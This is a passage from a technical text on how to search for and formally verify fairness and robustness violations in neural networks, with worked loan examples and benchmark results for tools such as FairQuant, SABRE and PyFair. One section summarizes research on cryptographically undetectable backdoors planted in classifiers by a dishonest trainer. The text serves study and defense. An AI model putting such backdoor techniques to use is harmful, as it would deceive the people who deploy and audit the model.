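| Dataset and protected attribute | Found by Latent Imitator | Share of random inputs | Share of dataset records |
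|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, race | 132,018 | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Census Income, age | 148,221 | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| Bank Marketing, age | 145,901 | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| German Credit, gender | 164,569 | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German Credit, age | 261,504 | 42.0% | 42.2% |
| MEPS, gender | 109,701 | 7.8% | 11.7% |

With age protected, the search found almost the same number of discriminatory inputs on Census Income and Bank Marketing, although random inputs were 2.4 times as likely to be discriminatory on Bank Marketing as on Census Income. On Census Income, real records were about 2.5 times as likely to be discriminatory as random inputs, so random inputs understate the problem there. The share of real records that are discriminatory is a better basis for estimating how many people a network affects, provided that the dataset resembles the people who will apply.

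The largest count came from German Credit with age as the protected attribute. Violations were easy to find there because 42% of random inputs were discriminatory, even though Latent Imitator's flat boundary fitted that dataset's network worst.

Du and Chen report a third kind of rate, the share of 10,000 generated inputs that are discriminatory. This share depends heavily on the search tool. On Census Income with gender protected, it was 32.5% for NeuronFair and 22.6% for symbolic generation, although both tested the same type of network. The share can help compare tools, but it doesn't estimate how many applicants a network treats unfairly.

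None of these rates shows how many separate faults cause the violating pairs. Akash and colleagues instead group pairs into regions of the input space. They label each pair by whether the two decisions agree, then train a decision tree to predict the label. Each path to a "disagree" leaf gives a rule describing one region. In the hiring program, 97 rules covered 98% of the 2,250 pairs, and one of those rules covered 301 pairs.

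Even so, 97 rules don't mean 97 faults. Write $r$ for an applicant's college rank without the ethnic penalty. Apart from the exception for top colleges, the decision changes when

$$r - 5 < y \le r .$$

On a graph of experience against college rank, the violating inputs form a single slanted strip. The decision tree can only cut along one feature at a time, so it has to cover the strip with many small rectangles. All the rectangles have the same cause, because ethnicity affects college rank and the program relies on that rank.

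The size of the output gap adds information that is missing from counts of violating pairs and the regions that contain them. For applicants the loan network discriminates against, the difference between the two scores is 15 at an income of 25 and falls to 7.5 as income approaches 32.5. Latent Imitator probably finds many pairs with small gaps, because it searches near the decision boundary. A small gap can still mean that an applicant is denied the loan, so gap size is a better guide to which pairs to examine first than to which ones count as discrimination.

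## Combining search with sound relational verifiers

A search and a sound verifier together bound $M$, the largest change in output that any admissible pair produces. The change in output for any admissible pair that the search finds is a lower bound $L \le M$. The verifier gives an upper bound $U \ge M$, because its approximations include every output that the network can produce and possibly some that it can't. If a property tolerates changes of up to $\delta$, the pair refutes it when $L > \delta$, and the verifier proves it when $U \le \delta$. The property remains undecided when $L \le \delta < U$.

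In the earlier example, $f(x) = 10 \cdot \max(0, x - 0.9)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, with inputs at most 0.05 apart. If a search finds the pair 0.896 and 0.946, whose outputs are 0 and 0.46, then $L = 0.46$.

For the upper bound, a verifier can cut the interval into pieces of width $h$ and use interval analysis, which tracks only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. If the smaller input $x$ lies between $a$ and $a + h$, the larger input $x'$ is at most $a + h + 0.05$. The function never falls, so

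$$f(x') - f(x) \ \le\ f(a + h + 0.05) - f(a) \ \le\ 10\,(h + 0.05).$$

This gives $U = 0.60$ for $h = 0.01$ and $U = 0.51$ for $h = 0.001$.

| Tolerance | Pieces of width 0.01 | Pieces of width 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | refuted | refuted |
| 0.48 | undecided | undecided |
| 0.50 | undecided | undecided |
| 0.55 | undecided | proved |
| 0.65 | proved | proved |

The exact maximum is 0.5, so the property with a tolerance of 0.48 is false. A better search will find a violation, but using finer pieces will never settle the question. The property with a tolerance of 0.50 is true, so no search can refute it, but this kind of interval analysis can't prove it either because $10(h + 0.05)$ is always above 0.5. Proving it requires a more precise verifier, such as one that tracks the difference between the two copies.

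### How search and proof help each other

A search usually takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it first. The pair 0.896 and 0.946 refutes the tolerance of 0.40 before the verifier runs.

If the search finds no violation, the verifier can split only the pieces it hasn't yet proved. With a tolerance of 0.55 and pieces of width 0.01, the first pass proves 95 of the 100 pieces. The other five, between 0.90 and 0.95, have a bound of 0.60. Cutting each of these into ten completes the proof after 150 bounds in total, whereas cutting the whole interval that finely takes 1,000.

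The unproved pieces also show where to search. With a tolerance of 0.48, they cover the inputs from 0.89 to 0.96. If a tester picks the smaller input at random from the whole interval and adds 0.05 to get the larger one, the pair violates the property about 5% of the time, compared with 87% if the tester picks the smaller input only from the unproved pieces.

A pair can speed up a solver that is computing the exact maximum. The solver can skip every piece whose upper bound is no higher than $L$, and $L = 0.46$ rules out 93 of the 100 pieces. The solver can also start from the values that the pair assigns to every neuron in both copies, using them as hints. VHAGaR passes the results of its attack to a solver in this way.

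Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, built several of these ideas into Charon, a verifier for local robustness. Given a region of inputs that should all belong to one class, Charon works as follows:

1. It uses gradients to search the region for the input where the correct class has the smallest lead over the others. If another class draws level or wins, it returns this input as a counterexample.
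2. Otherwise it tries to prove the property for the whole region, using an approximation such as boxes or more complicated symmetric shapes called zonotopes.
3. If the proof fails, it splits the region in two and repeats the process on each part.

When the search finds no violation, Charon uses the best input found to choose the approximation and where to split the input region. Anderson and colleagues tuned the rule for these choices on a set of training problems. Splitting makes the proof easier because approximations are more precise on small regions. It also makes the search less likely to get stuck at a local optimum far from a violation.

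Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex, two other verifiers of the time. Its proofs are sound, but a counterexample it reports may fall short of violating the property by up to a small distance $\delta$, so a tester should run the network on it to check. Charon checks one input at a time, but the same loop could search for input pairs in a two-copy network.

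### Fairify: partition, prune, solve

Fairify (Biswas and Rajan, 2023) checks a whole input domain for individual discrimination. It splits the domain into a fixed number of parts and, for each part, removes the neurons that have no effect there. In the loan network, for example, $h_2$ is zero for both sexes at incomes above 40, and $h_1$ is zero at incomes below 20. Fairify then passes the smaller network to a constraint solver, which returns a violating pair, a proof that none exists, or "unknown" if it runs out of time.

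According to *Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025), Fairify found violations in 19 of 25 classifiers, left six undecided and verified none. Nearly every ordinary network discriminates somewhere, so an overall verdict is not very informative. It would be more useful to know how much of the domain is free of discrimination.

Fairify's answers for the separate parts are a poor measure of how much of the domain is fair. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a credit-risk network with nine neurons, for which Fairify divided the domain into 201 parts. It found a violating pair in 194 parts, proved six fair and left one unknown. The six proved parts are 3% of the domain. In each of the 194 parts with a violating pair, the solver stopped at the first pair, so almost everything else in that part remained undecided.

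### FairQuant: shares of the domain

FairQuant, the tool that Kim and colleagues built, computes how much of the domain it can certify as fair, how much it can show to be unfair, and how much remains undecided. It starts with the whole domain as one piece and repeats these steps:

1. It computes bounds on the score for each value of the protected attribute, using a form of interval analysis that also keeps track of how neurons depend on the inputs.
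2. If all the scores are on the same side of the decision threshold, it certifies the piece. If all the scores for one group are above the threshold and all those for the other are below, it counts the whole piece as falsified.
3. Otherwise it splits the piece in half along the feature that could affect the score most, which it estimates by multiplying the feature's gradient by its range.

For the loan network, the only feature to split is income.

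| Incomes | Scores for $s = 0$ | Scores for $s = 1$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 | 25 to 75 | 25 to 75 | certified |
| 0 to just under 25 | $-5$ to just under 0 | $-45$ to $-15$ | certified |
| 37.5 to 50 | 12.5 to 25 | 10 to 25 | certified |
| 25 to 31.25 | 0 to 6.25 | $-15$ to $-2.5$ | falsified |
| 31.25 to 37.5 | 6.25 to 12.5 | $-2.5$ to 10 | undecided |

After four splits, 87.5% of incomes are certified, 6.25% are falsified and 6.25% are undecided. The discriminatory share is therefore between 6.25% and 12.5%, and the exact figure is 7.5%. More splits would narrow the range.

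Real domains have far more features, so FairQuant has to limit the splitting. Once it has split a piece 15 times, it tests up to ten random pairs in it before each further split. If one of them violates the property, FairQuant stops splitting the piece and leaves all of it undecided. It always stops after 20 splits, when a piece covers about a millionth of the domain.

This rule saves time but makes FairQuant report much of the discrimination as undecided. In the loan example, if FairQuant had tested a pair with an income of 30 before the last split and then stopped, it would have reported 12.5% as undecided and nothing as falsified, although 60% of that undecided piece is discriminatory.

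Kim and colleagues compared FairQuant with Fairify on 32 networks, including the 25 from the Fairify study, with a limit of 30 minutes per network. FairQuant found violating pairs in all 32, including the six that Fairify had left undecided in the original study. Fairify found violating pairs in 20. The table shows some of the results.

| Dataset | Features | Neurons | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | Falsified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
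|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 16 | 300 | 3.7% | 87.0% | 0% | 71 s |
| German Credit | 20 | 9 | 3.0% | 58.4% | 0% | 7 s |
| Census Income | 13 | 128 | 0% | 19.1% | 0% | 4 min |
| Census Income | 13 | 124 | 0.01% | 31.7% | 0% | 4 min |
| COMPAS | 6 | 124 | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.01 s |
| COMPAS | 6 | 10,000 | 0% | 97.6% | 2.4% | 101 s |

The falsified share was 0% for every network trained on Bank Marketing, German Credit or Census Income, although FairQuant found up to 71,012 violating pairs in a single network. A falsified share of zero is no evidence that a network is fair. Like the earlier rates for random inputs, these shares weight all combinations of feature values equally.

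The size of the input domain matters more for FairQuant than the size of the network. The small COMPAS domain explains much of the seemingly large gain in scale at 10,000 neurons. For all seven COMPAS networks, each violating pair accounts for 0.16% of the domain, or one part in 625, so the domain apparently contains only 625 pairs. Checking all of them directly would take 1,250 runs of the network. The COMPAS and Census Income networks with 124 neurons have the same number of layers, but FairQuant settled the whole COMPAS domain in a hundredth of a second and left 68% of the Census Income domain undecided after four minutes.

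### Spurious counterexamples

When a proof fails, many verifiers return the pair for which their approximation allows the largest violation. This pair may be spurious. Suppose a verifier for the one-dimensional example tracks only the difference between the two copies. Its bound is 0.5 across the whole interval, so with a tolerance of 0.40 it might return the pair 0.30 and 0.35, even though the network outputs zero for both.

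A spurious pair shows that the approximation is too loose, so the verifier has to refine it and try again. The property may still be false. In this example, the pair 0.896 and 0.946 violates it.

SABRE, the 2026 verifier by Fukuda and colleagues, automates this process for global robustness. It first computes bounds with an existing verifier, RaVeN, which tracks the difference between the copies at every neuron. If these bounds don't prove the property, SABRE runs the network on the pair that RaVeN returns. If the pair violates the property, the search ends. Otherwise, SABRE splits the problem into two smaller ones and repeats the check on each.

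SABRE splits on the difference between the copies at a chosen neuron. Let $\Delta x$ be the difference between the two values that enter a ReLU, and $\Delta y$ the difference between the two that leave it. If $\Delta x$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, RaVeN's basic approximation is

$$\frac{l\,(u - \Delta x)}{u - l} \ \le\ \Delta y \ \le\ \frac{u\,(\Delta x - l)}{u - l}.$$

With $l = -0.05$ and $u = 0.05$, this allows $\Delta y$ to be as large as 0.025 when $\Delta x$ is zero, although a ReLU maps equal inputs to equal outputs. SABRE handles $\Delta x \ge 0$ and $\Delta x \le 0$ separately. In the first case $\Delta y$ lies between 0 and $\Delta x$, and in the second between $\Delta x$ and 0, so $\Delta y$ must be zero when $\Delta x$ is zero.

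Older methods split on whether a single neuron in one copy is active. In a small example from the SABRE paper, this kind of split bounds the output difference to the range $-0.15$ to 0.15, while a split on a difference gives $-0.067$ to 0.15. The second range is narrower, but its upper end is still 0.15, so this one split wouldn't help to prove a smaller tolerance.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems based on ACAS Xu, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a dataset of traffic signs. The time limits ranged from seven minutes to two hours. The table shows how many problems RaVeN solved alone and how many more each kind of splitting solved. For splitting on single neurons, the table gives the better result of two versions.

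| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | RaVeN alone | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting on single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| GTSRB | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 319 of the 817 problems, or 39%. SABRE chooses where to split by estimating how much each split would improve the bounds, using a linear program that approximates the whole problem. This choice mattered a great deal. When SABRE chose at random instead, it solved only 44 additional problems on ACAS Xu and nine on GTSRB.

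On CIFAR-10, splitting on single neurons worked better than SABRE when the two inputs were very close, solving 16 problems to SABRE's five with pixel differences of at most 1/256. With differences of up to 3/256, SABRE solved eight problems and single-neuron splitting solved four. Fukuda and colleagues suggest that splitting on differences helps less when those differences are already small.

SABRE is also incomplete. Knowing that $\Delta x$ is positive doesn't determine whether either copy of the neuron is active, so the approximation can remain too loose even after every possible split. Splitting on single neurons eventually makes every ReLU linear but can take far too long.

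The proofs for images cover much less than the term "global robustness" suggests. Each proof covers only the close pairs inside a small box around one chosen image, in which each pixel can change by at most 2/256 to 12/256. The ACAS Xu problems instead use the operating ranges from the original benchmark.

### Using counterexamples in training

COMET, the tool from *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020), uses a solver to find violations of monotonicity and adds them to the training process. This encourages the network to be monotone but guarantees nothing, because the retrained network may violate the property elsewhere. The guarantee comes from changing how the network makes predictions. If the output must not fall as feature $j$ rises, COMET can replace $f(x)$ with the highest output at any lower or equal value of that feature,

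$$\hat f(x) = \max_{u \le x_j} f(x \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } u).$$

If the network gives scores of 5, 4 and 6 to three rising incomes, the corrected scores are 5, 5 and 6, because each corrected score is the maximum of the network's scores at that income and all lower ones. Raising the income only adds candidates to this maximum, so the corrected score cannot fall. But a solver has to find the maximum for every prediction, so the method suits only networks small enough for the solver to handle quickly.

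SMiLE, by Francobaldi and colleagues, instead trains a network until a solver proves that no violating pair exists in the input domain. It changes the network's structure to make this practical. The main part, called the backbone, turns an input into eight numbers. Two much simpler networks compute a lower and an upper limit for each number, and SMiLE clips any number outside its limits. A final linear layer turns the clipped numbers into the output.

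The solver can now ignore the backbone and look for two admissible inputs, and any backbone output values within their limits, that would make the network's outputs violate the property. If no such combination exists, the property holds whatever the backbone computes. A combination the solver finds may be spurious, because the backbone may never produce those values. SMiLE trains against it anyway, which keeps the guarantee sound but can restrict the network more than necessary.

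SMiLE trains on each counterexample until the network no longer violates the property on it, then uses the solver to find another. The penalty for a violation grows as long as the violation remains. SMiLE ties the counterexample's eight numbers to the limits, so they move when the limits do. Otherwise, the easiest way to remove a counterexample would be to shift the limits slightly so that its numbers fall outside them, and a nearly identical one would replace it.

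Most networks still have small violations after this stage. SMiLE then stops training for accuracy and alternates between finding a counterexample and adjusting the weights. If the solver proves that no counterexamples remain, the network is guaranteed to satisfy the property. If time runs out first, the solver still provides an upper bound on the worst violation.

All the networks in the experiments reached zero violation. For the fairness property, the backbone had two layers of 32 ReLU neurons, and the networks that set the limits had only four hidden neurons each. For global robustness in recognising a handwritten zero, the backbone had six convolutional layers and a layer of 32 neurons, and the limits were linear functions of the pixels.

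The robustness guarantee reduced accuracy on unchanged images. In the experiment with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the SMiLE networks averaged 95.9% on these images, compared with 99.6% for an ordinary network. Under attack, their accuracy was 92.2%, while the ordinary network's fell to 66.8%. CROWN-IBP, a training method designed for robustness, did better than SMiLE on both measures, with 99.6% and 99.3%. It enforces robustness only around the training images, so it has to compute new bounds for each image it certifies, which took 11.2 seconds for 1,000 images. SMiLE took 0.03 seconds because its global guarantee limits how far any score can move, so it only has to compare each image's score with that limit.

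Repair starts from a network that already discriminates. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, take a set of discriminatory inputs and consider all the variants of each one that differ in the protected attributes. They can also allow small changes to the other features. Their tool, ProF, works in two stages:

1. It bounds the values of the last hidden layer over all the variants of each input, and uses gradient descent to shrink these ranges while preserving accuracy.
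2. It asks a solver for the smallest change to the output layer that gives all the variants of each input the same decision.

Tighter bounds allow a smaller repair. In an example from the paper, the output is $1 - 0.1h_1 - 0.1h_2$ and must not be negative. Bounding the two neurons separately gives each a maximum of 14. To keep the output non-negative when both equal 14, the repair must shrink the weights from 0.1 to about 0.036. But the neurons can't both reach 14 for the same input, and their sum never exceeds 16, so weights of 0.0625 would be enough. ProF's bounds track how the neurons depend on the inputs. They limit the sum to 19.6, which allows weights of about 0.051.

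A repair always exists, because the solver could set all the output layer's weights to zero and give everyone the same decision. Removing discrimination without losing accuracy is harder, so ProF looks for the smallest change.

The proof covers only the inputs in the repair set and their variants. Ma and colleagues report that discrimination also fell elsewhere, by an average of 95.9% on the full datasets and 93.2% over the whole input space. The best earlier repair method achieved reductions of 71.4% and 72.7%. Because these reductions were measured rather than proved, a search may still find violating pairs in the repaired network.

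Zhang and Sun avoid repair by starting with a network that is already fair. A network whose weights are all zero gives everyone the same answer, so it can't discriminate, but it also trains poorly. They therefore start with small random weights and use a verifier to check that the network is fair, which is much easier before it has learned to make accurate predictions. They then allow only training updates that provably preserve fairness over the whole domain, so the finished network needs no further verification.

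## Why finding no violating pair is weak evidence

Verifiers often run out of time, so for many networks a tester has only the result of a search. If the search found no violating pair, it is tempting to argue like this:

1. If the network had a violating pair, this search would probably have found one.
2. The search found none.
3. So the network probably has no violating pair.

Finding no violating pair is strong evidence that none exists only if the search has high detection power, which is the probability that it finds a violation if one exists. Testers rarely know that probability. Even a high probability may not be enough if most networks of the same kind have violating pairs.

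### Detection power and Bayes' rule

Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the network has a violating pair, and let $w$ be the detection power. A falsifier that checks every pair on the network never reports a violation where there is none. After a search that finds nothing, Bayes' rule therefore gives

$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{p\,(1-w)}{p\,(1-w) + (1-p)} .$$

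With $p = 0.9$ and $w = 0.5$, this is $0.45 / 0.55$, or about 0.82. The failed search lowers the probability of a violation by only eight percentage points. The table gives the result for other values.

| Detection power | Probability of a violation, starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

For individual discrimination, a 90% starting probability that a network has a violating pair is not too pessimistic, since Kim and colleagues found such pairs in all 32 networks they tested with FairQuant.

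Repeating a failed search may add no evidence. Suppose that before any search, a network has a 90% probability of containing a violation. If each of ten runs had an independent 50% chance of finding an existing violation, ten failures would lower that probability to below 1%. But suppose the search always succeeds on half of the networks that have violations and never succeeds on the other half, perhaps because it gets no useful gradient there. A run still has a 50% chance, on average, of finding an existing violation, but the first failure lowers the probability to 82% and the next nine leave it unchanged.

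### Why detection power can be low

Violating pairs can occupy a tiny part of the input domain. In the loan network, 7.5% of incomes are discriminatory, so a hundred random tests will almost certainly find one. Suppose instead that a network has five features and discriminates only when each lies in a particular 6% of its range. The discriminatory share of the domain is then $0.06^5$, less than one in a million. A million random tests would miss this region 46% of the time.

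A search can also miss violations because of where it starts. Tools that start from training records may never search far from them, although the property covers the whole domain. For example, sampling from an image dataset missed the high-confidence violations that VHAGaR found.

If a search follows gradients, it can stop where the gradient is zero, as it often is when both inputs lie in the same linear region. Some networks go further and give useless gradients almost everywhere, although violations are common. *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from 2023 (*Trustworthy Machine Learning*), distinguishes three causes of such obfuscated gradients:

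- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the network contains a step that has no derivative.
- Stochastic gradients vary at random, because the network or its input does.
- Exploding or vanishing gradients become extremely large or small, often because the defence feeds the output of one network evaluation into the next.

Suppose the bank rounds each income to the nearest thousand dollars before passing it to the loan network. Hardly any decisions change, but the slope of the network's output with respect to income is now zero almost everywhere, so a gradient search never moves from its starting income. A randomly chosen income still reveals discrimination about 8% of the time.

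*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that were meant to resist adversarial attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Ordinary attacks seemed to fail against such defences, but attacks designed for each kind of obfuscation could get around them.

Testers can look for signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a random search that succeeds where a gradient search fails. Athalye and colleagues' work led to a list of five such signs, which many researchers then used as a test. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn that a network that shows none of the five signs may still have obfuscated gradients.

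Quan and colleagues' retraining experiment with EIDIG suggests that retraining a network on the pairs a search found can make the same search less able to find the violating pairs that remain.

### Violations that no efficient search can find

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are some violations that no efficient search can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the bank's decision on any application by changing the application very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

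One theorem concerns testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. If secure digital signatures exist, the company can add such a backdoor to any classifier, and no efficient algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the original and backdoored versions differ. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for two particular training methods, even testers who can see the weights and the training data cannot efficiently distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. The company uses the prescribed algorithm and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof for learning with random Fourier features assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, and the proof for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer assumes that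 a problem called Sparse PCA is hard.

Suppose the original classifier gives the same decision to every application close to a certain applicant's. If the backdoored version gives two of these applications different decisions, it must differ from the original on at least one of them. A search that uses neither the key nor the weights therefore has almost no chance of finding such a pair, although the company can produce one at will.

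The theorems show that such networks can exist, not that ordinary training produces them. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that if an attacker can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with full access to the network and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct the rule that triggers the backdoor. This result doesn't affect Goldwasser and colleagues' constructions, because none of them relies on poisoned labels. The one based on digital signatures alters a finished classifier, and the other two tamper with the random numbers used in training.

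### How PyCT and PyFair search

Experiments by Huang and colleagues (revised 2026) show how often searches miss violations in ordinary networks. The experiments used PyCT, a concolic testing tool for Python programs, and PyFair, the team's extension of it.

PyCT treats each ReLU as a branch in a program, since its argument is either positive or not. To test a record, it goes through these steps:

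1. It runs the network on the record, treating the protected values as unknowns, and notes which side of each branch the run takes.
2. For each branch, it writes a formula that keeps the earlier branches as they were and reverses this one. It puts these formulas in a queue.
3. It takes the next formula and asks a constraint solver for protected values that satisfy it.
4. If the solver finds some, PyCT runs the network on the changed record. If the decision differs from the original one, it reports a violating pair. Otherwise, it adds the new run's branches to the queue and continues.

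In the loan network, suppose the record has $s = 0$ and an income of $i = 30$. The neuron $h_2$ is off because $40s - i$ is $-30$. Switching it on requires $40s > 30$, so the solver returns $s = 1$, and the bank refuses the changed application. *Influence-Guided Concolic Testing of Transformer Robustness* (2025) reports that the speed of this search depends heavily on which formula the solver gets next, and it ranks the branches by their influence on the decision instead of taking them in order.

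PyCT never changes a record's unprotected features, so it can't find a violating pair if it starts from an income of 50. PyFair applies the same procedure to the two-copy network but allows the solver to change every feature. From the same start, it can switch on $h_2$ in the copy with $s = 1$ by lowering the income below 40. If the solver returns 30, the pair is a violation. If it returns 35, the bank approves both applicants, and PyFair must also branch on the decision itself to be sure of finding the violation.

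### What the tools missed in 25 networks

Huang and colleagues ran PyCT on the 25 networks that Biswas and Rajan had collected for Fairify. The protected attribute was race for Census Income, age for Bank Marketing and sex for German Credit. PyCT had up to 1,500 seeds per network, and Fairify had a limit of 30 minutes. Huang and colleagues also measured a "sampled bias" by drawing 100 records from the dataset, changing the protected attribute in each to a random value, and counting how many decisions changed. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the counts.

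| Networks | Sampled bias | Networks in which PyCT found a pair | Networks in which Fairify found a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 for Census Income | 0.78% to 2.48% | 12 | 8 |
| BM1 to BM4, for Bank Marketing | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| BM5 to BM8, for Bank Marketing | 0.45% to 1.42% | 4 | 3 |
| GC1 to GC3, for German Credit | 0.98% to 2.07% | 3 | 3 |
| GC4, for German Credit | 0% | 0 | 1 |
| GC5, for German Credit | 0% | 0 | 0 |

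PyCT found violating pairs in 23 of 25 networks and Fairify in 19. Kim and colleagues later found pairs in all 25, so a search that found none in one of these networks probably missed them. Sampling also missed violations in six networks, including the four bank networks where both PyCT and Fairify found them.

A network can have a sampled bias of 0% and still have many violations, as the bank networks show. In BM2, Fairify found a violating pair in 30 of the 141 parts of the domain it had time to try. The sampling test used only real customers, with one random age tried for each. If only one age in 70 would change a customer's decision, this test misses that customer 69 times out of 70. A solver can check all the ages together, but this can be slow. For BM4, PyCT took a recorded ten hours to go through 590 inputs and more than 147,000 unsolvable formulas.

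### Did the tools search the same domain?

The comparison between PyCT and Fairify is fair only if both tools searched the same set of pairs. Huang and colleagues say they used the same protected attributes and datasets, but they don't give the bounds PyCT used for each feature. Biswas and Rajan took Fairify's bounds from the training data. If PyCT's solver could choose an age outside those bounds, it could report pairs that Fairify's bounds excluded.

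PyCT found its pair in BM2 after 13 inputs, whereas sampling found nothing in about 10,000 draws. PyCT may have been lucky, or its solver may have tried ages that sampling did not. The time limits also differed, since some of PyCT's runs took much longer than 30 minutes.

Fairify's domain was also larger because it could combine any values of the unprotected features, while PyCT could change only the protected values in its fixed seeds. This probably explains why PyCT found no violating pair for GC4 after trying all 1,500 seeds. For the same model, Fairify found violating pairs in two of the 201 parts of the domain and proved that the other 199 contain none. Huang and colleagues suggest that their seeds weren't diverse enough.

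PyCT's search of GC4 was also weaker than the number of seeds suggests. It gave the solver ten formulas for each seed, and none of the 15,000 had a solution. The published algorithm compares decisions only after the solver produces a changed record, so PyCT apparently never compared the decisions for two sexes. But a protected attribute can change a decision without switching any hidden neuron. For example, a bank could subtract 10 points from the score of every applicant with $s = 1$. Comparing the decisions directly might not have helped on these seeds, though, because the sampling test compared them on the dataset and found no difference.

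PyFair doesn't depend on seeds in this way, but it also failed on GC4. With age and sex both protected, it stopped after 1,841 seconds and 2,091 formulas without finding a pair. It ran out of time on GC5, but found violating pairs in the other 15 two-copy networks tested.

### Retrained and artificially fair networks

Huang and colleagues tested a census network before and after retraining on discriminatory inputs, with race, age and sex as the protected attributes. Retraining lowered the sampled bias from 9.33% to 2.61% with inputs from ADF, and to 1.00% and 1.24% with inputs from two versions of EIDIG. PyFair still found a violating pair in each retrained network.

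These searches took four to seven hours, compared with more than eight for the original network. PyFair solved only 9 to 13 formulas for each retrained network, so it needed about half an hour per formula. If Huang and colleagues had stopped after 30 minutes, as they did in other experiments, PyFair would have reported nothing for any of these networks.

In their last experiment, they made the five German Credit networks fair by setting all weights from the age input to zero. They also replaced the final sigmoid with a direct comparison between the score and the threshold, so that PyFair could encode the decision exactly. For GC4, this raised the number of initial branches from 20 to 22, which suggests that the earlier runs had no branch for the decision in either copy.

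PyFair proved two of the five networks fair by exploring all their feasible paths within the 30-minute limit. The fair version of GC4, which has ten hidden neurons, took 40 seconds, while the fair version of GC3, which has nine, took 1,798 seconds, just under the limit. PyFair ran out of time on the other three, which have 50 to 124 hidden neurons, even though a person can see from the weights that age has no effect.

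GC5 is the clearest example of why a failed search is weak evidence. Kim and colleagues report that the original network has violating pairs and that the modified one has none for age. PyFair ran out of time on both without finding a pair, so its results did not indicate which network was fair.

### Measuring detection power

Testers can measure detection power by running the search on networks known to have violations and counting how often it finds one. PyCT found violating pairs in 23 of the 25 networks in the Fairify benchmark, so its power there is 92% if all 25 have such pairs. If a network had a 90% chance of having a violation before the search, a failed search with that power would lower the chance to 42%.

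But this average includes many networks in which violations are easy to find. Of the six networks with a sampled bias of 0%, PyCT found violations in four, a power of 67%. With that power, the same calculation gives a 75% chance that a violation exists after a failed search. Six networks are too few for a precise estimate, but a tester whose network has already passed a sampling test should use figures from networks like these.

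For most networks, nobody knows whether a violation exists. Even in the annual competition for neural network verifiers, the correct answers are generally unknown in advance, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Testers can plant violations themselves to get networks that are known to contain one.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, did this for defences against adversarial attacks. For each test image, they sampled some points close to it and others at the largest permitted distance. They replaced only the network's last layer, training the new one to separate the two groups. The image and the distant points then belonged to different classes, so an adversarial example was certain to exist. They then ran the attack that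 the defence's inventors had used and counted how often it succeeded.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied this test to 13 published defences and required a success rate of at least 95%. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. One attack found only 4% of the planted violations, because part of the network kept adapting while the attack was running. After they fixed this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack succeeded every time. On the actual defence, the share of images that withstood the attack fell from the reported 60% to at most 1%.

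A similar test could work for discrimination. A tester could pick a record, retrain the network's last layer so that changing the applicant's sex in that record changes the decision, and run the search on the modified network. Repeating this with many records would give an estimate of how often the search finds a violation when one exists.

Passing such a test does not guarantee that an attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues found two flawed evaluations that passed. In one, the attack worked, but the evaluators had aimed it at the network's predicted labels instead of the true ones, so it sometimes changed a wrong prediction to the right one. In the other, the planted violations were so easy to find that random search succeeded more than 75% of the time. Planted violations can also be too hard to find, and four improved attacks failed the test although they were strong enough to break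 the defences.

The result therefore depends on how well the tester hides the violations. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to check whether verifiers would falsely report a proof, so they hid the violations as well as they could. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify 260 chosen inputs by a narrow margin and to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran a gradient attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. These attacks missed the violations in 206 of the 260 cases, so their power was at most 21%. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary, although the permitted changes were 0.2 and 0.5.

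Three established verifiers reported proofs for some of these networks despite the planted violations, which exposed bugs in the verifiers' code. Without planted violations, such bugs can go unnoticed because no search finds a violation that disproves the result. In the 2023 competition, no tool found a violation in a set of vision transformer problems, and the verifier Marabou reported proofs for all of them. The organisers later found that its proofs were unsound. The 2025 competition (*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025) included SoundnessBench problems that all have violations.

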